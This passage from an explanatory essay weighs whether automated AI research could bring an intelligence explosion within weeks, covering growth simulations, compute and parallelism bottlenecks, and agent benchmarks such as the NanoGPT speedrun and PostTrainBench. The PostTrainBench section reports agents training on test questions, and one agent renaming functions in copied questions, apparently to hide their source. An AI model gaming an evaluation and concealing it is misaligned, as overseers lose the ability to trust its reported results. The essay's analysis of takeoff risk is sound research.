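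Their value of r took more adjustments. They began with Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. They raised it to 4 to account for improvements after pretraining, then lowered it to 3 for the lack of new compute for experiments and to 1.7 for the lack of new hardware scales to explore. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy gains that researchers will have used up by then.

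The result, 1.2, is sensitive to every step. For the doubling at the start, Davidson and Houlden used small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. They trusted the experiments more but settled on 2. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps unchanged, r would have been about 1, which is the threshold.

The simulation itself is simple. Each time software doubles, the program calculates the length of the next doubling:

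next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

It then lowers r slightly, so that r reaches zero when software hits its limit. Using the Monte Carlo method, Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and counted how often a given amount of progress fitted into a given period. They assume half of recent AI progress has come from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress is equivalent to six years' worth of software progress.

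| Amount of overall progress | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the first column to 60% and 20%, and say that nobody should trust more than one significant figure. They think progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

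With all four inputs at their middle values, most of the acceleration comes from the immediate speed-up. Making software progress eight times faster makes overall progress four times faster, which is already enough to fit three years of progress into nine months. Feedback adds little because r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, or about two years' worth of progress. The 60% figure therefore depends largely on the guess about how much automation speeds up software progress on the first day.

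They report nothing for periods shorter than four months, but their results imply a minimum chance of rapid progress within four weeks. Five four-week periods cover four months, so if ten years of progress fit into four months, at least one of those periods must contain two years' worth. By their figures, the chance that some four-week period contains two years of progress is therefore at least 12%. That period could come well after AI takes over the research.

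A rough calculation from their ranges gives about a 10% chance of a year of overall progress in the first four weeks of an explosion, and a few percent for three years of progress. They measure software by the number of extra copies an improvement is worth, and by that measure it has been doubling every three months. A year of overall progress is two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Fitting eight doublings into 28 days would require one every three and a half days, 26 times as fast as the recent pace. Only about 7% of the simulated explosions would start that fast, but some slower ones would speed up enough during the month to reach eight doublings, which raises the chance to about 10%.

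Using guesses by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden estimate that six years' progress could turn 30,000 AI researchers as capable as top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million that think 120 times as fast as a person. Each of these would surpass the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one. If superhuman intelligence begins at that level, reaching it in four weeks would require those six years' progress to happen 78 times as fast. The estimate leaves out any progress needed for AI to get from the level of the median human to that of top experts.

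In a variant of the simulation, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, and the chance of the same progress in four months rises to 24%. Davidson and Houlden think progress is faster because they also gave this variant a higher r and more room to improve, since it begins when software is further from its limits. Another variant, which allows for retraining each new system, gives nearly the same results as the original.

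### How much better can software get?

The least certain input is the distance to the limits of software, which matters most in the runs where r stays high. Davidson and Houlden start with the gap between AI training and human learning. If the first AI able to automate research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, as they suppose, the gap is 10,000-fold. Because there is uncertainty on both sides, they allow anything from 100-fold to a million-fold.

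Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far a perfect learner could exceed a person. A brain receives little data for its size, which might account for a factor of 10 to 100,000. Higher-quality lessons could contribute a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the physical constraints on brains another 3 to 100. People also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to AI research, which contributes a further factor of at least 3 to 10. Smaller factors cover differences between people, better coordination and fundamentally better learning algorithms. Multiplying all the low figures gives about 10⁴, and multiplying all the high ones gives about 10¹⁴. They reduced the upper estimate to 10¹⁰ because it seemed extreme and because some gains might overlap.

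One commenter asked why the allowance for fundamentally better algorithms was 3 to 30 and not 300 or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson conceded that this range was especially poorly grounded and that a wider one would be reasonable and make very dramatic explosions more likely. But he maintained that the paper contained real evidence about the size of an explosion. Ten years of progress would need about a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency, more than many technologies have ever achieved, and r could easily fall below 1 on the way.

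Another commenter thought that even 10¹⁴ was not obviously too high, because the cost of a transistor fell about a hundred-millionfold between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, while this estimate starts at the human brain. He then raised the simulation's upper limit on gains beyond human learning from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶ and reran it. The chance of three years' progress in a year hardly changed. The chance of ten years' progress in a year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years' progress within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. Each run in that last group must include a four-week period with at least three years of progress. The case for the most extreme speeds therefore depends heavily on the upper limit, which nobody knows.

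The largest efficiency gain that Epoch AI had confidently measured was about a hundredfold, which makes gains of a million or more look implausible. But the same commenter pointed out that this figure measures the reduction in compute needed for a fixed task. That reduction may have a limit, even if the same amount of compute could go on producing more capable programs for much longer. Davidson agreed that this weakened the historical argument, and knew of no data on how much more capable programs could become with the same compute.

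A limit may also apply to only one approach to AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research that gets harder as it nears a ceiling, but a new architecture or scientific idea can raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. The paper's "reproduction number" compares how much each gain in ability helps later research with how much harder that research has become, and like r, it has a threshold at 1.

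Burtsev places human-level AI halfway to the ceiling and superhuman AI four-fifths of the way there. Getting from one to the other takes 72 years without feedback in his reference case, and 0.45 years (about 23 weeks) with the strongest feedback he tries. He chose the feedback strength to show different kinds of behaviour and does not offer the result as a forecast.

His model also includes a delay, set at six months in these scenarios, before a gain in ability makes research more productive. When research is very fast, this delay limits how quickly a small extra gain can grow. With a reproduction number of 2, the gain can at best double every six months, however many researchers are at work, and doubling every two weeks would require a delay of only about two weeks.

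## Delays and bottlenecks: training time, experiments, data and real-world tests

Most growth equations treat AI progress as smooth, with every small improvement immediately helping with the next. But a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Burtsev's model includes this delay as a fixed number. Ord builds his theory of intelligence explosions around the delay, or generation time, and argues that it can matter more than the size of each improvement.

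### Generation time

Each step of a feedback loop in AI research can take a long time. Ord gives a range from seconds, for an AI system that improves its own scaffolding (the software around a model), through months, for a better pretraining method, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. By comparison, when a microphone picks up its own speaker from 30 metres away, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Those steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the growth well.

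Suppose each trip around the loop takes a month. Only 12 trips fit into a year, and 12 finite gains add up to a finite ability, however large each gain is. The singularity in the growth equation therefore disappears. It can return only if the trips keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact condition, with Tₙ for the length of the nth loop and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ability becomes infinite on a fixed date if and only if

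T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If the first loop lasts one month and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many loops fit into two months, and a gain of one point per loop is enough for a singularity. But if the loops last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on, their total length grows without limit, so no gain per loop, however large, would produce one.

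A takeoff doesn't need infinite ability, so the theorem does not rule out a takeoff within weeks. Whether one could happen that fast depends on how many loops fit into four weeks and how much each loop adds.

| Length of one loop | Loops completed in four weeks | Total gain at 2x per loop | Total gain at 1.1x per loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 0 | None | None |
| One week | 4 | 16-fold | 1.5-fold |
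| One day | 28 | 268 million-fold | 14-fold |

If a tenfold rise in effective compute counts as a year of progress at today's pace, then doubling it every week for four weeks would equal about 14 months of progress. Gains of 10% a day over the same four weeks would equal about the same, and gains of 10% a week only about two months. To fit three years of progress into four weeks, each weekly loop would have to multiply effective compute by 5.6, or each daily loop would have to raise it by 28%. Better algorithms currently raise efficiency by about 3.5% a week.

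Ord thinks the generation time will probably hit a floor. He suggests an explosion might begin with people doing the research and ability growing exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once they can get no shorter, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed, provided that each generation still multiplies ability by the same factor. Eventually the improvements run out and ability levels off.

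A takeoff could happen within weeks during the machine-speed period without any further acceleration, but only if progress were very fast. Ord's example of a dangerous pace is ten times the human one, which would bring a decade of progress in a year but only about nine months of progress in four weeks.

### Training runs and shorter loops

The largest training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, who cite a July 2025 analysis by Epoch AI. In that analysis, Epoch AI expected runs to stop getting longer by around 2027. If a human-level system began designing its successor on the day it arrived, it could not finish a run that long within four weeks.

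The developer might already be training another model, which could appear a few weeks after the first. But people would have designed most of it, so AI would have contributed little to the research behind it.

AI could also make training faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the time to train a language model by 1%. Shortening a 13-week run to one week would take about 255 cuts of that size. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly shorten the training of their successors. If training time started at 13 weeks and halved with each generation, an endless series of generations would fit into 26 weeks. The first would still take 13 weeks, and the halving would have to stop at some point. A developer that uses a better algorithm to finish training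 sooner also gives up the better model it could have produced in a full-length run.

The remaining option is to improve an existing model. Chan and colleagues suggest repeated post-training, and developers can also give a model better tools or scaffolding. Developers can repeat either process many times in a month, but these methods may have less room for improvement. Ord expects a fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffolding to make some progress and then stall.

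The history of reasoning models makes a fast takeoff look more plausible. Developers taught models to reason largely through post-training, and gained about eight months of progress at today's rate. A takeoff that covered three years of progress in a month would need four or five advances of that size. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence on how much training time would slow an intelligence explosion, or on how much the workarounds could help.

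Accounting for retraining time barely changed the results of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. But the shortest period they considered was four months, and a three-month delay would matter far more if the period were four weeks.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company's 2,000 researchers share 200,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips each. If 20 million AI researchers replaced them, every 100 researchers would share one chip. They could think about what to test for as long as they liked, but they couldn't run more experiments. Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) calls this limit one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

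The objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments better. If σ is 0, labour and compute are like drivers and lorries: once every lorry has a driver, adding drivers does not increase deliveries. The table uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to show how much research speeds up when labour grows but compute for experiments stays fixed. It gives labour and compute equal weight and assumes that extra researchers do not duplicate each other's work.

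| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.8 | 5-fold | 11-fold | 16-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35-fold | 3,200-fold | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, software can grow explosively only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They consider this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion on their own. But a takeoff within weeks could happen with only a temporary speedup. At σ = 0.8, research could go up to 16 times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace would take just over three weeks at best.

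Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should buy much more compute per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, which means that halving the price of compute relative to wages leads a company to use six times as much compute per employee.

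The second method counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. If the largest models need five times as much compute as before while the price of compute halves, a full-size experiment costs 2.5 times as much. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

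Both methods use the fact that companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The first method uses the price of raw compute, which fell relative to wages, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input. The second uses the cost of near-frontier experiments instead. Because that cost rose relative to wages, companies seem to have spent more on compute because they could not replace it.

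The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate "badly wrong". Another estimate, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, suggests that research used more compute than training, not less. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

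The first estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of compute. Excluding the 2024 data or using only DeepMind's data made little difference to either estimate.

When time is short, it matters more how much small experiments reveal about large models. Suppose a group of chips takes 13 weeks to train a frontier model. In four weeks, the same chips can do 31% of a full run. If experiments must be at least a tenth of full scale to be informative, the chips can complete three in that time. If a thousandth of full scale is enough, they can complete about 300, one after another, at a little over two hours each. Three experiments would give even a brilliant workforce little evidence to work with, but 300 well-chosen ones might accomplish a great deal.

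Chan, Davidson and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that AI might learn to do this better. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, such an advance would have the same effect as adding chips. If AI researchers could learn as much from experiments a tenth of the size, the same hardware could run ten times as many. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI researchers could turn to approaches that need less compute.

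More efficient training answers the objection less well than it seems to. A better algorithm reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets the developer train a more capable frontier model on the same chips. If experiments must keep pace with the frontier to be useful, the developer can run no more of them than before.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Davidson's note objected to how people use the formula. In the commenter's example, a company has today's chips but only one employee, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary researcher. Someone there could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would hardly speed up Bob's work, although real companies already go much faster than Bob could. The maximum speedup depends on which input is scarce at the start. At σ = 0.5, research can go at most twice as fast if compute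 has half the weight, and at most ten times as fast if it has a tenth.

The available estimates suggest that compute has more weight than this. In one calculation, Ho and Whitfill give compute about two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. With σ at 1, this cuts the returns to research effort to a third of their value, so estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and an acceleration would fade. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company test this directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper substitute, they propose a survey that asks research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

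### Limits on parallel work

Even with unlimited experiments, a million researchers couldn't work a million times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell develops this objection in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that his limit on parallel work adds another parameter to the usual growth equation, so returns to research effort above 1 are no longer enough for an explosion. Records of companies with a few thousand researchers could not reveal a limit that appears only at 100,000.

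To estimate roughly how far software could improve within weeks, suppose the AI workforce immediately makes research 100 times faster but can't speed it up further. Software now doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, so the first doubling would take about 33 hours. With research effort fixed, each later doubling would take about twice as long as the one before if improvements get harder to find at the rate in Chan and colleagues' example. After four weeks, software would be about 21 times more efficient, equal to roughly 16 months of progress at today's pace. A thousandfold gain in the same four weeks, equal to three years of progress, would require research to be nearly 5,000 times faster from the first day.

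Running more copies of an AI cannot raise this limit, but faster thinking can, and so can better judgement if it leads to a solution in fewer steps. Progress in AI could therefore raise the limit, though how quickly is unknown.

A LessWrong post on Trammell's paper points out that the objection applies only to explosive growth in technology. An economy could still grow explosively if robots replaced people in physical work, since more robots could produce more goods without any new ideas. That kind of growth requires factories and raw materials, so it offers little support for a takeoff within weeks.

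### Tasks that still need people

Even a small amount of human work can hold back an otherwise automated process. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific research. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S).

Making 40% of the work 90 times faster speeds up the whole by only about 65%. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI does. To make research 13 times faster, AI would have to take over at least 92% of it, leaving people about three hours of a 40-hour week. A 39-fold speed-up requires more than 97%, which leaves about one hour, and a 130-fold speed-up requires more than 99%, which leaves about 18 minutes. A weekly meeting to decide which results to trust could take all of that time.

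Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic because people can change the bottlenecks, by doing less of the slow work or doing it differently. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) accordingly separates the strength of the bottlenecks from the share of tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

The human share can also shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with a parameter μ (mu), where a 1% improvement in technology removes μ% of the tasks that only people can do. Cutting the human share from 8% to 0.8% takes a tenfold improvement in technology if μ is 1, and a hundredfold improvement if μ is 0.5. A takeoff could therefore start slowly and speed up as the last human tasks disappeared. The paper leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so even a high μ would not guarantee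 an explosion.

Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the hardest may be research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing. If taste is the last task left to humans, automating it could suddenly accelerate progress. But a system with expert taste would be well above a median human, so this acceleration might begin long after human-level AI arrives.

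### Feedback through hardware and revenue

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself may become strong enough when combined with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) treats research fields as a network in which progress in one field helps the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper finds that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce explosive growth, even if some tasks resist automation.

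Two weak feedback loops can combine to make growth accelerate. In a made-up example, making software 10% better raises the rate of software improvement by 6% and the rate of hardware improvement by 5%, while making hardware 10% better raises the hardware rate by 6% and the software rate by 5%. If only software improves, its rate rises by 6% for every 10% gain, so its percentage growth slows. If both improve by 10%, each rate rises by about 11%, slightly more than the gain itself, so growth accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues explain that, in general, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of a table of these effects is above 1. This eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole network of effects, and in the example it is 1.1.

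Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns its developer more money to spend on chips and data, which make the next AI better still. Davidson and colleagues' condition includes this effect. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* divides hardware feedback into two loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them.

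These loops make an eventual intelligence explosion more likely, but they add little to the chance of a takeoff within weeks. The eigenvalue determines whether growth accelerates, not how long each loop takes. AI might design a better chip on the first day of a takeoff, but manufacturing and installing it would take far longer than four weeks. Revenue can arrive faster, but within four weeks it could mostly buy or rent existing chips.

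### Superhuman at AI research, but not at everything

Even a takeoff that overcame all these obstacles might not produce superhuman intelligence, because AI research depends on only some of the abilities that make up intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the research loop to continue. A company's AI could therefore keep getting better at AI research while its performance in medicine, management or politics hardly changed.

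Whether broad ability keeps up with skill at AI research depends on how much each gain in algorithms improves both. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds ten points to a system's score on a test of AI research. On a test of broader work, the first doubling adds five points, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. After ten doublings, the system has gained 100 points on the first test and just under ten on the second, where its total gain would never reach ten however many doublings followed.

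Cunningham and colleagues expect an acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answers. It might bring new materials from computational chemistry and solutions to old mathematical problems, while messier fields advance slowly.

Some parts of AI research are easier to improve than others. Cunningham and colleagues use this to explain why AI progress may come in what they call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute by a factor of 100 roughly halves the total, and cutting it to zero would do hardly any better. The spurt then ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process. Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs a model uses a chip at 50% of its potential, research can at most double the code's efficiency.

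A growth spurt could easily last four weeks. To people inside the company, it might look exactly like the start of an intelligence explosion, with AI systems finding improvements faster than people could read about them. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens next.

He also shows that a measure of ability can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One such measure is the average number of tasks a system completes before it makes a mistake. A system that is right 99% of the time completes about 100, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes about 1,000. A system that is always right has an infinite score, although it is only one percentage point more accurate than the first. METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly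 reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Ord makes a similar point about effective compute. Even with unlimited effective compute, today's methods might not produce good results in fields where no algorithm can score the answers.

Better data could help in those fields, but researchers disagree about how much data limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite one paper arguing that most algorithmic progress acts like an increase in the supply of data, so data need not become a bottleneck. They also cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If Millidge is right, AI researchers would have to produce better training material for each field they wanted to improve, and for many fields that material would have to come from outside the data centre.

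Some of the slow fields might speed up. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a system built to do well on AI research benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Narrow progress could then quickly become broad. This is the most plausible way for a research explosion to produce general superintelligence, since it would remove the need for millions of practice attempts. But even a system that can learn from a single example has to wait for that example. If it makes a new kind of forecast about next quarter's sales, it will take three months to find out whether it was right.

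## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

How much these bottlenecks matter depends partly on how good AI systems are at research, which several groups have tested. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) sorts these tests by how the results are judged. In most of them, a program computes a score, such as how long a training run takes. In a few, people read the finished research and judge its quality. So far, AI systems have done much better on the tests scored by a program.

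### RE-Bench and apple-picking

RE-Bench, published in 2024, compared human experts with AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools without help. Both attempted seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. The agents did better than the humans when time was short but worse when it was long. Those agents are now out of date, but the same pattern has appeared in later tests.

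METR (2026) explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches fills a basket faster than a person with a ladder, but then runs out of apples while the person keeps picking. This also explains why a company can't double the improvement by running a cheap agent twice, since the low branches are already bare on the second run. If the comparison holds, millions of copies of one model could exhaust the easy improvements in days and then stall, unless those improvements enabled the next model to make harder ones.

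### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard of text prediction as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, which together cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. METR estimates that the records took about 1,650 hours of work, worth roughly $250,000.

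Since January 2025, each 1% improvement has taken about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours, mostly on ideas that failed, to set six records that together saved 9.8%. It also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from the code. The estimates for the six records matched the contributors' recollections poorly, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

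The cost per 1% improvement barely changed while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the growth equation, that would put β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, near zero, and automated research would then accelerate very easily. But METR doubts that the cost would stay flat over a wider range, and a single doubling in speed on one small model is weak evidence for a general rule about AI research.

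METR then gave six models the code from record 78, set in March 2026, along with 32 chips and up to $10,000 each to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR ran the code again. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. Based on METR's estimate of human costs, $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

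METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, with Opus 4.8's the highest. They depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400 if a 1% gain costs people $10,000, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000.

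The agents look better when measured in calendar time. From January 2025 to April 2026, the contributors cut training time by 57%, an average of just under 1% every five days. Over five days, Opus 4.8 therefore reduced training time faster than the whole community did on average, although most contributors were working part-time. It could not have kept up this pace, because its gains slowed as it spent more.

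The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70% of the agents' ideas but called most of them "fiddling with knobs", meaning small changes to settings. His favorite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text. Other changes only exploited the fact that the run ends at a set target, for instance by freezing part of the network once it was almost there.

An earlier analysis by METR (2026) suggests that being limited to this kind of work is less of a handicap than it sounds. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up over the first 77 records. AI systems shared credit with human partners for four of those records. None of the four relied on a deep idea, but one system found that the code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

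Newer models do better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the contest about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. The table shows how much of the gap between the starting code and the human record some of these models closed.

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
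| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |

No model reached the human record. Fable 5 came closest, but it made half of its progress on the first day and needed more than a week for the other half. This slowdown fits the apple-picking account, in which the easy improvements are found first. More capable models can find harder improvements, and this ability is rising quickly, since the models in the table came out within months of each other.

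### From 3-fold to 52-fold

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a far larger result on a similar job. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code four times faster.

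A 52-fold gain and a 1.5% gain can both be right because the starting points were so different. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. In the speedrun, gains became more expensive over time. Before January 2025, when contributors were mostly applying known techniques, each 1% gain cost about $200 of labour, less than a tenth of the later cost. Opus 4.8 started with code that had already been through 78 rounds of improvement. Experts have also spent years working on leading developers' training code, so the speedrun is probably the better guide to how much an agent could speed it up.

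The comparison between models is more informative because every model faced the same task. In eleven months, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a person does in a working day to doing far better. But it isn't clear how many hours a person would need to reach 52-fold, or whether most people could, so we can't convert the result into a rate of research.

### PostTrainBench

Post-training is one of the few ways to improve a model several times within four weeks, which makes *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) especially relevant to a short takeoff. Each agent got a small pretrained model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests. The tests covered mathematics, science, programming, use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. The agent got no starter code or training data. The human baseline was the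 version of each model that its developer had post-trained and released.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' versions and 7.5% for the untouched models. Much of the gain was easy to achieve, because untouched models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% mainly by teaching the models to follow instructions, and think that matching the developers would require harder methods such as reinforcement learning.

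On some individual tests, the agents' models outscored the official versions. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The agent had ten hours on one chip, while official post-training can take thousands of chip-hours. But the agent had to train the model for only one skill, while Google wanted it to be good at many.

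Scores rose fast between generations of agents, from 9.9% for a model released in September 2025 to 23.2% about six months later. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives later results for one of the four small models, Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. Its version scored higher than the developer's at calling functions (93.5% to 84%) but much lower in creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). At this rate, agents may soon match the developers of small models on average, though probably not yet on tasks where quality is hard to check.

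Longer runs helped only some agents. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours. Many agents quit hours before their time ran out.

Some agents also cheated. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for violations, and it flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs, mostly for training on the test questions or close copies of them. In one case the agent had changed the names of functions in the copied questions, apparently to hide where they came from. An unattended research loop could build on false gains like these, or on random variation like that which GPT-5 mistook for improvement in the speedrun. METR caught GPT-5's mistake by running each claimed improvement more than 40 times. That check is practical when a run takes 90 seconds, but it can't be done within four weeks if a run takes three months.

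### A weak teacher and a strong student

The most impressive result with an automatic score comes from AI safety research. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them without always knowing the right answers. Researchers imitate this problem by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. They measure success by the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers:

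share recovered = (strong model with weak teacher − weak teacher alone) ÷ (strong model with correct answers − weak teacher alone)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers but 70% when trained by the weak teacher, then training by the weak teacher has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas for closing the gap, run the experiments and share their findings. According to Anthropic, two researchers first spent seven days refining four of the best existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then recovered 97% in five more days. This took 800 hours of agent time, equivalent to six or seven agents working around the clock, and cost about $18,000.

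The agents gained about four and a half times as much per day as the two people had. This ratio may understate the agents' advantage, because they had nearly reached the maximum score and had little left to gain. It could also be too high, because the baseline comes from only two people working for a week. Even if the ratio is accurate, it is about a third of the 13-fold speed-up needed to fit a year of progress into four weeks.

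People chose the problem and designed the score, and the winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The experiment's strong model had four billion adjustable numbers, and its teacher had half a billion. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten significantly, so the first success was not limited to one problem. These agents also had a score to aim at, because public benchmarks already measured each behaviour.

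### Two rejected papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research without giving the agent a score to improve. They recruited two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent received each team's central research question, without the paper or its findings, and had six days to write a paper. It had $3,000 to spend on running the model, more money for chips, and full access to the web. Members of the two teams then reviewed the agent's papers as if for the conference.

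One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal numbers. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug that the organisers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

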